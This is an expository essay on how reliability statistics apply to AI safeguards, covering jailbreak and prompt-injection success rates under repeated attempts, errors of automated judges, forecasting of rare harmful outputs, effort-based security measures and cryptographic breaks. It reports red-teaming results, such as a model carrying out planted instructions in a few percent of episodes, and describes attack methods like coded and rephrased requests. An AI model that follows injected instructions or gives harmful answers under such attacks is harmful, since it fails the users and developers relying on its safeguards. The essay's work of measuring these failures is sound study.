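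Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how much a test result weakens when real use differs from the test. They divide demands into classes, such as different kinds of accident at a power station. If class *i* makes up a share *tᵢ* of the tests and *uᵢ* of real use, the upper bound on the failure probability grows by a factor of at most about

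$$S = \max_i \frac{u_i}{t_i}$$

In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, which gives 95 percent confidence that its failure probability is below about 0.001. Only six of the tests, or 0.2 percent, belong to the rarest class. If that class makes up 10.2 percent of real demands, 51 times the share the testers assumed, the exact bound on the failure probability rises to about 0.04, somewhat less than the formula's maximum.

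An attacker can push this much further by sending nothing but demands from the rarest class. Then only six of the 3,000 tests are relevant, and with the same confidence they support a bound of just

$$1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$$

If the attacker uses an input that no test covered, and the system may respond to it differently than to similar inputs, the tests give no useful bound.

Bishop and Povyakalo recommend extra tests for rare classes. In the example, 300 more tests of the rarest class would keep the bound at about 0.002 instead of 0.04. This works well when engineers are unsure how often an accident will happen, but less well against an attacker, who can look for a narrower class than any the testers thought of.

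*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach* also treats security separately from reliability, because security requires analyzing a malicious actor. An attacker's success may still be informative if someone records how much effort it took, but that effort is a different measurement from the failure rate in ordinary use.

### What the statistics need even without an attacker

Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets for this kind of test. The test demands must be distributed like real ones, the runs must be independent, and the testers must be able to detect any failure. There must also be more than 100 tests, and none may fail.

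A reactor protection system comes close to meeting these conditions. It normally resets after each shutdown, so every demand finds it in the same state, and the right response to each simulated accident is to shut the reactor down. EDF Energy (2024) still lists tests drawn at random from a probability distribution among its ways of building confidence in nuclear equipment. The conditions are harder to meet for a language model, because messages in one conversation share a context, and a model that has gone wrong once may be more likely to go wrong in the next message. It can also be hard to tell whether an answer counts as a failure.

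If failures come in clusters, a long run of successes can be misleading. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software whose failure probability is too high may still be very likely to pass a long test, for instance because the conditions that make it fail have not come up yet.

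Salako and Muhammad found that when an assessor has some doubt about independence, each further success at first raises the assessor's worst-case confidence, but eventually more successes lower it towards zero. This happens because a very long run without failures begins to look like the result of unusually easy conditions that have persisted.

The test mix is another weak point. A company that wants to reuse software may argue that years of trouble-free service have proved it reliable. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes this argument as almost impossible to apply. Showing with 99 percent confidence that a program will run for 100,000 hours without failure takes nearly 500,000 failure-free hours. Throughout that time, the version and operating conditions must stay the same, and any failure must be detected. Small changes in use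 can invalidate the result, because software may behave very differently on two inputs that look almost alike.

Engineers can sometimes allow for uncertainty about the mix of tasks. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) assesses systems in which several language models work together. Its method groups tasks by difficulty, estimates a failure probability for each group, and calculates the overall result for a range of possible mixes. This shows how uncertain the result is, but an assessor who misses an important kind of task will still get the wrong answer.

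A new version can also invalidate much of the evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies this for driverless cars. A well-known RAND Corporation study calculated that a company would need 275 million miles without a fatality to be 95 percent confident that its car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers do. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, the requirement falls to 69 million miles if the company already has good reason to be 90 percent confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, and rises to 476 million if it is only 10 percent confident.

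Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles and the company updates the software. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more miles. If it is 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million more, and if it is 80 percent sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's requirement because the company had strong evidence about the old design but has only a weaker comparison to support the new one.

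### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Some systems have targets far stricter than one failure in 1,000 demands. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this requirement reasonable. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. But they argue that no feasible amount of testing can show that a complex program meets the requirement.

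Suppose a program has run for *t₀* hours without failing, failures would arrive at a constant average rate, and the observer starts with no information about that rate. With a suitable prior for this kind of ignorance, the chance that the program will run for another *t* hours without failing is

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When *t* equals *t₀*, this probability is one half. The observer would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years on a single machine, to have an even chance of seeing a billion more.

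Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing continues, so it does not close the gap. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control program, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

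An engineer could instead start with a strong prior belief that the program is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle but doubt that anyone could justify a strong enough belief. They consider several possible grounds for one:

- A company may have a good record. If its method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and there is no other information, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is only 11 in 12.
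- Mathematicians may prove that the program meets its specification. But the proof concerns a formal description, which may leave out something important about the real system or its surroundings.
- Several teams may write separate versions of the program, so that one can cover for another. In experiments, this improved reliability by much less than engineers would expect if the versions failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

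Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini allow that engineers might achieve such reliability, but argue that the engineers would not know until the system had been in use for a very long time. They recommend designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. The reactor in the 1997 case followed this approach, since its other layers of defence allowed the software a target of 0.001.

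### How far does the comparison with aviation go?

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and that it took 50 years for deaths per passenger-kilometre to fall by roughly a factor of 100. He uses the comparison to argue that AI will not become safe on its own just because people have strong reasons to want it safe.

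Barak gives two reasons why AI safety is harder than airline safety. First, AI developers do not have 50 years. He compares the progress of AI to going from bicycles to spaceships within a decade. Second, it is less clear what to measure. An airline can check whether each flight landed safely, but a general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, including misuse, misinformation and harm that the system causes by itself.

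The shortage of time may matter less for counting failures than for fixing them. By the Beta calculation, showing with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 16 million takes about 74 million trials without a failure. Airlines need a long time to make that many flights, while a widely used language model can receive billions of inputs. But those inputs have to go to the same version of the model, and frequent updates interrupt the count.

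Detecting failures is a more serious problem. A fatal crash is hard to overlook, but a user who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot may never find out that it was wrong. If nobody notices half of the failures, the system will look twice as safe as it is, even in a perfect sample of real use.

Barak leaves attackers out of his two points but discusses them later in the essay. He expects AI agents to take in material from many parties with conflicting interests, and wants them to follow their specifications even when an adversary supplies part of the input. He writes that nobody yet knows how to achieve this.

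## What do measured failure rates of AI safeguards tell us?

Reliability engineers want failure rates from random samples of ordinary use. Most published rates for AI safeguards instead come from tests in which someone deliberately attacks the safeguard, often many times. The results depend heavily on what the testers count.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives two counts of the same attacks. Beam is a language model that anyone can download, and Reflection AI hired the security firm Gray Swan to attack it before release. Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker trained on tactics from human red-teaming competitions. Each scenario had one harmful goal, and Shade could make up to 200 attempts at it. In the biological weapons scenarios, an attempt succeeded if Beam's answer earned at least 13 of 18 points on a list of dangerous details.

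The attack success rate, which counts individual attempts, was low in every domain, but the break rate, which counts scenarios, was often high. Shade broke fewer than half of the 50 biological and 50 chemical scenarios. It broke most of the scenarios on cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

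Reflection AI points out that Shade deliberately explores many unproductive paths. The low attack success rate is therefore partly a result of how Shade searches. A more efficient attacker might break the same scenarios with fewer failed attempts, which would raise the rate even if Beam stayed the same.

Two simpler tests produced much lower failure rates. Reflection AI planted one fixed message in the material that Beam read, and Beam carried out the planted instruction in 3.1 percent of 949 episodes in one test and 3.6 percent of 560 in the other. When the company added a short policy telling the model to ignore such instructions, the rates fell to 0.3 percent and zero. As the company says, observing no successful attacks does not mean the failure rate is zero. Even if the 560 episodes were independent random draws, they would give 95 percent confidence only that the true rate for that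 one message is below about 0.5 percent.

### What repeated attempts do to a 1 percent rate

A low attack success rate and a high break rate are easy to reconcile. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1 percent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

With 200 attempts, Shade's limit, it is 87 percent.

This calculation assumes that every scenario has the same 1 percent chance of breaking on each attempt. An average of 1 percent could also come from a safeguard that always fails in one scenario out of 100 and never fails in the other 99:

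| Safeguard | Average success per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success in 100 attempts | Scenarios where all 100 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario breaks 1% of the time | 1% | 63% | Practically none |
| One scenario in 100 always breaks | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first safeguard has no single gap to close, so its developer could limit the number of attempts, for example by suspending accounts that keep trying, or make the model more resistant in general. Cutting the chance of success per attempt to 0.1 percent would reduce the break rate over 100 attempts to about 10 percent. Limiting attempts would not help the second safeguard, because an attacker with the right goal succeeds on the first try. Its developer has to find and fix the one bad scenario.

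Someone who has found a single break can repeat the attack to learn which case it resembles. Over 20 more attempts, the first safeguard would most likely hold every time, and the second would fail every time. To separate reliable attacks from lucky ones, *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the count in the table's last column, which treats a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds.

Real models seem to lie between these two extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38 and 99 percent. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others,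 although repeated attempts on one scenario may also have been too similar to be independent.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation. They give each harmful request its own chance of success per attempt and assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, with parameters *α* and *β*. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests that break at least once is then

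$$\text{break rate}(N) \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor, 10 to the power −*α*. If *α* is small, many requests have almost no chance of breaking, and the unbroken share shrinks slowly.

The share of scenarios in which Opus 4.5 remained unbroken fell from 66.4 percent at ten attempts to 37 percent at 100, a factor of 0.56. As a rough illustration, if the next tenfold increase in attempts reduced the share by the same factor, about 21 percent of scenarios would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Two data points are weak evidence for a forecast, but Feng and colleagues tested the method with more data. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the break rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66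 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

They also found that a ranking of attacks based on one attempt can reverse with more attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was ahead on the first attempt, but another had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They caution that the fitted curve describes only the chosen set of requests and could change with a different set.

Asking a model the same question many times can produce failures without a jailbreak. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly worded harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the questions when it always chose its most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when the team sampled 10,000 answers per question. For Olmo-3-7B, the share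 rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

### When are two success rates comparable?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful when the two rates estimate comparable quantities and each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to. A medical researcher would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, because those quantities are not comparable.

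Their main example of the first problem is an older paper that reported 89 percent success for its own attack and 31 percent for a rival. The paper sampled 392 answers per request for its own attack and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but sampled only one answer per request for the rival. If each answer had a 1 percent chance of success, 392 answers would include at least one success about 98 percent of the time, so the extra answers alone could account for much of the difference.

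To test how well repetition alone works, Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a very high randomness setting, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88 percent for the best method on this model. The two studies used different systems to judge success, so the five-point gap may not mean much.

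The same 160 requests illustrate the second problem, because some of them were barely harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. The team judged that complying with the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven, and be clearly acceptable in two. When a model answers such a request, the attack success rate rises even though the model did nothing its developer meant to prevent.

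Developers' own figures are also hard to compare. VentureBeat reviewed safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic showed how prompt-injection results changed with the number of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, and Google published no such test. Rates for a single model can also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat had earlier reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack had succeeded 78.6 percent of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards.

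### How one attack setting can hide others

Most automated attacks have adjustable settings, and papers often report only the best result. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) compared the best setting with all the tested settings together, using 100 harmful requests and three small open models. One attack has a second language model revise the request after each reply, and another puts the request in an invented code.

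| Attack and target | Settings compared | Requests broken by the best setting | Requests broken by at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised requests, Mistral-7B | 3 | 69% | 88% |
| Coded requests, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 100% |
| Coded requests, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 43% |

The best setting was also far from typical. With the coded requests, the average setting broke only 16 percent of requests on Mistral-7B and 3 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who saw only the best result would overestimate how well the attack usually works and underestimate how many requests it can break. One who tested only a single poor setting might see no failures.

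Some of the extra coverage probably comes from more tries, since 36 settings give each request 36 chances instead of one. This makes little difference to an attacker, who can use all 36. But a developer who wants to know whether the settings exploit different weaknesses would need a fairer comparison, in which a single setting also gets 36 tries.

### Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes accumulate

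People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers usually have another language model judge which ones are harmful. Let *α* now stand for the true attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it flags by mistake. In one example, two systems both give harmful answers 50 percent of the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of each system's answers. The measured rates are 46 and 60 percent because the judge's mix of missed harmful answers and wrongly flagged harmless ones differs between the two systems.

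False positives distort a measured failure rate most when real failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, and the judge flags 90 percent of harmful answers and 1 percent of harmless ones. The measured rate is then about 1.1 percent, roughly eleven times the true rate, and about 92 percent of the flagged answers are harmless.

The effect on a break rate can be even larger. A judge might wrongly flag 1 percent of the answers from a model that never gives a harmful one. If the judge's errors are independent, it will flag at least one answer in 63 percent of scenarios after 100 attempts at each. The testers would then report that they had broken most scenarios, although the safeguard had never failed.

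*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows that this is a practical problem. The study ran five kinds of attack on four open models and used an automated judge to pick out apparently harmful answers. People then rated 6,642 of these and found 1,437, about 22 percent, to be harmful. In one comparison, an attack that tries many randomly altered versions of each request had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false positives.

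Four other automated judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced subset of these answers. That subset was harder than usual because it contained only answers that the first judge had already flagged. The study's evidence is strongest on false alarms. Nobody rated the answers that the first judge had passed as safe, so the study can't show how many real breaks it missed.

Cruder checks can mislead even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), an attack that only repeated each request had a 100 percent success rate when scored by a check that looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50 percent with a language model as judge and about 42 percent in an informal review by hand.

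### Is the reported break real?

The first question about a single reported break is therefore whether it is real. If only 22 percent of flagged answers are harmful, one flagged answer is probably a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. With ten, the chance that at least one is harmful rises to about 91 percent if the judge's errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, since a judge can make the same mistake about every answer of a certain type.

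Adding more automated judges is not a dependable solution either. On several requests in the study, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests and used a second, independent judgement to check every apparent success. Successes are usually a small share of all attempts, so rechecking only those takes much less work than rechecking everything.

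A human reviewer also needs to know which safety claim is being tested. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would not have worked. An answer with unworkable instructions refutes the claim that the model always refuses, but not the claim that it never gives useful help.

A confirmed break, even a rare one, can refute a claim that a safeguard never fails. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can provide this kind of "existence proof", but they criticize people who use its results as measurements.

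### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A test in which every attack fails can also be hard to interpret. In June 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to get an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret, and all of them failed. Willison thought models had become much harder to attack, but still advised against using one where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. For an observer with no other information, the reliability formula for a run of successes gives only about an even chance that another 6,000 similar attempts would all fail.

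Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information out of a test in which nothing goes wrong. Counting failures treats a model that refused easily the same as one that came close to answering. The team instead estimates how close each query came:

1. Draw a set of test queries and estimate each one's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that draws a harmful answer once in 1,000 samples has an elicitation probability of about 0.001.
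2. Convert each probability *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst query among *n*.

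In symbols, with *a* and *b* as the fitted constants and *Q*(*n*) as the score that one query in *n* reaches,

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b, \qquad p_{\text{worst}}(n) = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$$

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies unusually large values. For a wide class of distributions, the highest scores approach this pattern even if the rest of the distribution does not.

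A made-up example shows how the forecast risk grows with the number of queries. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability, which one query in 100 reaches, is one in a million, or 10⁻⁶. The highest is one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, and if the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by the same two thirds. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an exponent of about 2.67, which is a probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 should reach about one in 60. A developer who saw no harmful answers in the test would have good reason to expect some in deployment.

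The same fit gives the overall chance of at least one harmful answer when each of *n* queries receives one response:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

Here *pᵢ* is the elicitation probability of query *i*. This chance can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the team used small samples of these to predict how bad the worst query would be in much larger samples. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value.

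Across all the settings for this task, including smaller test sets, 72 percent of forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some of the others must have missed by far more. Forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it falsely reassures the developer. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten highest scores, produced forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

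Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of saying the same thing. A smaller trial sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. That is encouraging, but a developer who relied on such a forecast to decide on a release would still be wrong fairly often.

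### What if deployment differs from the test?

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues state both assumptions. They suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release, but accept that adversaries may change their queries in response to the model.

The forecast can fail badly without these assumptions, as it does for the filter with ten gaps in a million phrasings. A test of 1,000 random phrasings would miss all ten gaps about 99 percent of the time. Because the filter is deterministic, every elicitation probability in a test that missed them would be exactly zero, so there would be no rising trend from which to predict the success of an attacker who knew one of the gaps. The forecast works only if the worst failures are extreme versions of milder ones that a test can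 detect.

Ordinary changes of wording can also make a model much more likely to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase harmful questions without trying to make them more effective at getting past safeguards. When they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer was less than one in a million, but for one of 25 rephrasings it was 19 percent. A test set that lacks the wordings people use could therefore miss most of the risk.

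In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) selected the model that looked safest on one group of requests, then compared it with the model that was safest on a second group. When they divided the requests at random, the selected model's rate of harmful answers on the second group was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher. When the second group came from categories of harm missing from the first, the rate was 4.5 to 11.3 points higher. Their study is about choosing a model rather than forecasting rare events, but both depend on the assumption that new requests resemble the old ones.

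Searching directly for failures does not require a representative sample. But Jones and colleagues note that a search may find failures too rare to come up in practice, and may miss others by looking in the wrong place. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adds that a search reveals where and how a model fails, but not how likely that failure is. Researchers therefore need to measure how likely a failure found this way is before they can use it in an average-case judgement.

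### Follow-up work in 2026

Estimating elicitation probabilities by plain sampling is expensive. To observe a one-in-10,000 event even once, a tester needs about 10,000 samples on average. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost through importance sampling. They alter a model's internal calculations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, and then correct for the change:

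$$\hat{p}(c) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i \mid c)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here *c* is the query, the *k* answers *xᵢ* come from the unsafe version, and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to produce a harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The team could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers usually lack for commercial models. It also still relies on an automated judge.

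Angell and colleagues used these estimates to forecast the worst risk on new queries. From a test set of 30 percent of their 7,725 rephrased questions, they accurately predicted the results for the rest. But they split the questions at random, so rephrasings of the same question will usually have ended up in both groups, which is close to the ideal case for a forecast.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* presents a method for estimating how likely a behaviour is under an explicit distribution of prompts, without access to the model's internals. It notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which estimates how often behaviours occur under realistic prompts, becomes imprecise for very rare behaviours. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates for individual rare events, which could serve as inputs to Jones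 and colleagues' forecasts.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* changes the model rather than the forecast. It repeatedly splits training tasks at random into a small set for making a forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment. It trains an agent so that its worst case on the large set is easier to predict from the small one. Because the split is random, the two sets contain similar tasks, so an agent could become predictable on those tasks and still fail without warning when an attacker gives it a new kind of task.

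## Can a break be graded by what it costs the attacker?

A safeguard's failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. The word "broken" is not very informative either, because it covers both a safeguard that an expert beats in ten minutes and one that takes a month. A third measure is attack effort, which is the time, skill, money and computing power needed to get through. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left it out of their study of 12 defences, but other researchers have tried to base a theory of security on it.

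*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) begins by comparing security ratings with reliability engineering. Reliability engineers could estimate how often a system would fail in use, but security ratings, such as the levels in the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", reflected only the safeguards that designers had built in. A system with a higher rating was not necessarily harder to break into.

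### Why time is the wrong measure

Time works as a measure for accidental failures because a running system is always exposed to them. A deliberate breach requires an attacker, so a system that nobody attacks can run for years without being breached, and its owner learns little about how well it would resist an attack. Attackers may also do much of their work away from the target, for instance by practising on another system. For some attacks, time hardly matters. Whether a bribe works depends on its size, and someone who hides a malicious fault in a program before its release has done nearly all the work before anyone runs it.

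Littlewood and colleagues therefore replace time to failure with effort to breach. Let *E* be the effort that attackers spend before the next breach. The security function is the chance that the system withstands an effort of *e*:

$$R(e) = P(E > e)$$

The hazard rate is

$$h(e) = \frac{f(e)}{R(e)}$$

where *f* is the probability density of *E*. It is roughly the chance that one more unit of effort succeeds when everything before it has failed.

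Grading a break by the attacker's effort separates the strength of a system from the number and persistence of its attackers. Suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of withstanding 100 hours of attack and a 40 percent chance of withstanding 1,000. The chance of a breach is then 10 percent in a year when attackers spend 100 hours and 60 percent in a year when they spend 1,000, although the system is the same. To forecast next year's risk, the owner also has to estimate the attackers' effort, which is usually harder than estimating the system's strength.

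### Does every hour of attack count the same?

The hazard rate may rise or fall as an attack goes on. If a system has 10,000 possible passwords and an attacker tries them at random without repeating any, the first guess has a one-in-10,000 chance of working. After 9,900 failures, the next guess has a one-in-100 chance. The list of failed guesses has value even before the breach, since the attacker could sell it to someone else, who would then need less effort to break in.

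Other attackers begin with the ideas they consider most promising. If those fail, they spend each further hour on an idea less likely to work, so the hazard rate falls. There may also be no amount of effort that guarantees success, in which case *R*(*e*) levels off above zero.

If these tendencies happen to cancel out, the hazard rate is a constant *λ*, and

$$R(e) = e^{-\lambda e}$$

The first *e* on the right is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The average effort to breach is 1/*λ*. This would make failed attacks easy to interpret. After 3,000 hours of attack without a breach, a tester could be 95 percent confident that the average effort to breach is at least about 1,000 hours, because a system with a lower average would survive that long less than 5 percent of the time.

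But a constant hazard rate also implies that 300 people working for ten hours each are as dangerous as one person working for 3,000. Littlewood and colleagues question this. The 300 may all try the same obvious ideas, while the one person can learn from each failure, though a large group may also include somebody with an unusual idea. They also doubt that security will ever have the fixed operational profile that reliability testing depends on, since attackers drop ideas that fail and invent new ones.

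They wanted experiments to settle such questions. Some of the team were running a pilot in which "tame" attackers had permission to break into a chosen system. By recording activity on the system and interviewing the attackers, researchers might learn how much effort the attackers spent and what reward they got from a breach. The reward affects how long an attacker will keep going. It can be money, revenge or satisfied curiosity, or negative if the attacker is caught.

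In *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel reviewed attempts made between 1981 and 2008 to quantify security. He found it unclear whether most of the methods were valid, because researchers had seldom checked them against data from real systems. Many assumptions came from other fields, including reliability theory, with little evidence that they hold for security. His criticism applies most strongly to predictions from a model, such as the 1,000-hour figure above. A record that a certain team needed seven hours to break a certain system is more reliable, although it describes only that team.

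### How cryptographers price a break

Cryptographers have the strictest standard for what counts as a break, but they still pay close attention to how much computation an attack takes. Bruce Schneier remarked in December 2026 that they define "broken" differently from most people (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). An attack can count as a break because it takes fewer steps than the designers promised, even if nobody has the computing power to run it.

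The computation needed to break SIKE collapsed within a month. SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist future quantum computers. On 5 July 2022 the US standards agency NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its selection process for such methods. According to slides by Castryck and Decru, the best general attack on an ordinary computer at that point needed a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of *p*, a large prime number. In the smallest proposed version *p* has 434 binary digits, so the attack would take roughly 2¹⁰⁸ steps. At the end of July, Castryck and Decru posted a new attack. The published version, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023), reports breaking SIKE at this size in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

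Larger keys did not protect SIKE. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives the running time of the first attack code as less than an hour for the smallest version of SIKE and about 20 hours for the largest. A designer who hears of a break therefore needs to know how quickly the attack's running time grows with key size, as well as how long the attack takes today.

SHA-1 declined much more slowly. It is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. Someone who can produce collisions may be able to get a signature on a harmless document and attach it to a harmful one. *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020) dates the first theoretical attack to 2004 and the first actual collision to 2017. Many companies kept using SHA-1 in between, partly because nobody had produced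 a collision.

NIST began moving federal agencies off SHA-1 before anyone had published a collision. In March 2006 it told them to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and to use a newer family of hash functions for signatures after 2010 (NIST, 2022). Agencies could keep SHA-1 for purposes that don't depend on avoiding collisions, such as generating random numbers. In 2022 NIST recommended dropping it for everything, and said that security products still listing SHA-1 as an approved algorithm after the end of 2030 would lose their current status.

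The attacks kept getting cheaper. Leurent and Peyrin cut the work for an ordinary collision by a factor of about 11, to $11,000 in rented graphics processors. For $45,000, an attacker could produce a much more dangerous kind of collision by freely choosing how both files begin. Leurent and Peyrin used one of these to impersonate someone in PGP, a system for signing and encrypting messages. An agency that had followed the 2006 advice would have stopped signing with SHA-1 years before either attack was affordable.

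### A break that left the standard in place

AI systems now find attacks of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's model Mythos Preview weakened HAWK, a candidate for a digital signature standard. Breaking the smallest version should have taken 2⁶⁴ steps, but the new attack takes 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the original security but sacrifice much of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency. The newsletter article *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* reports that HAWK was withdrawn 17 hours after the attack became public, though its designers had known about the attack since June. HAWK was easy to give up because nobody used it, whereas SHA-1 was built into products everywhere.

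The lattice results of November 2026 had a different outcome. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are NIST's standards for agreeing on keys and for signing, and both are based on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain lattice problems of the same general type. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, gives the running time, for a fixed number of lattice components, as

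$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

where *n* is the size of each component. This grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected of any attack, so making *n* larger adds less security than they had believed.

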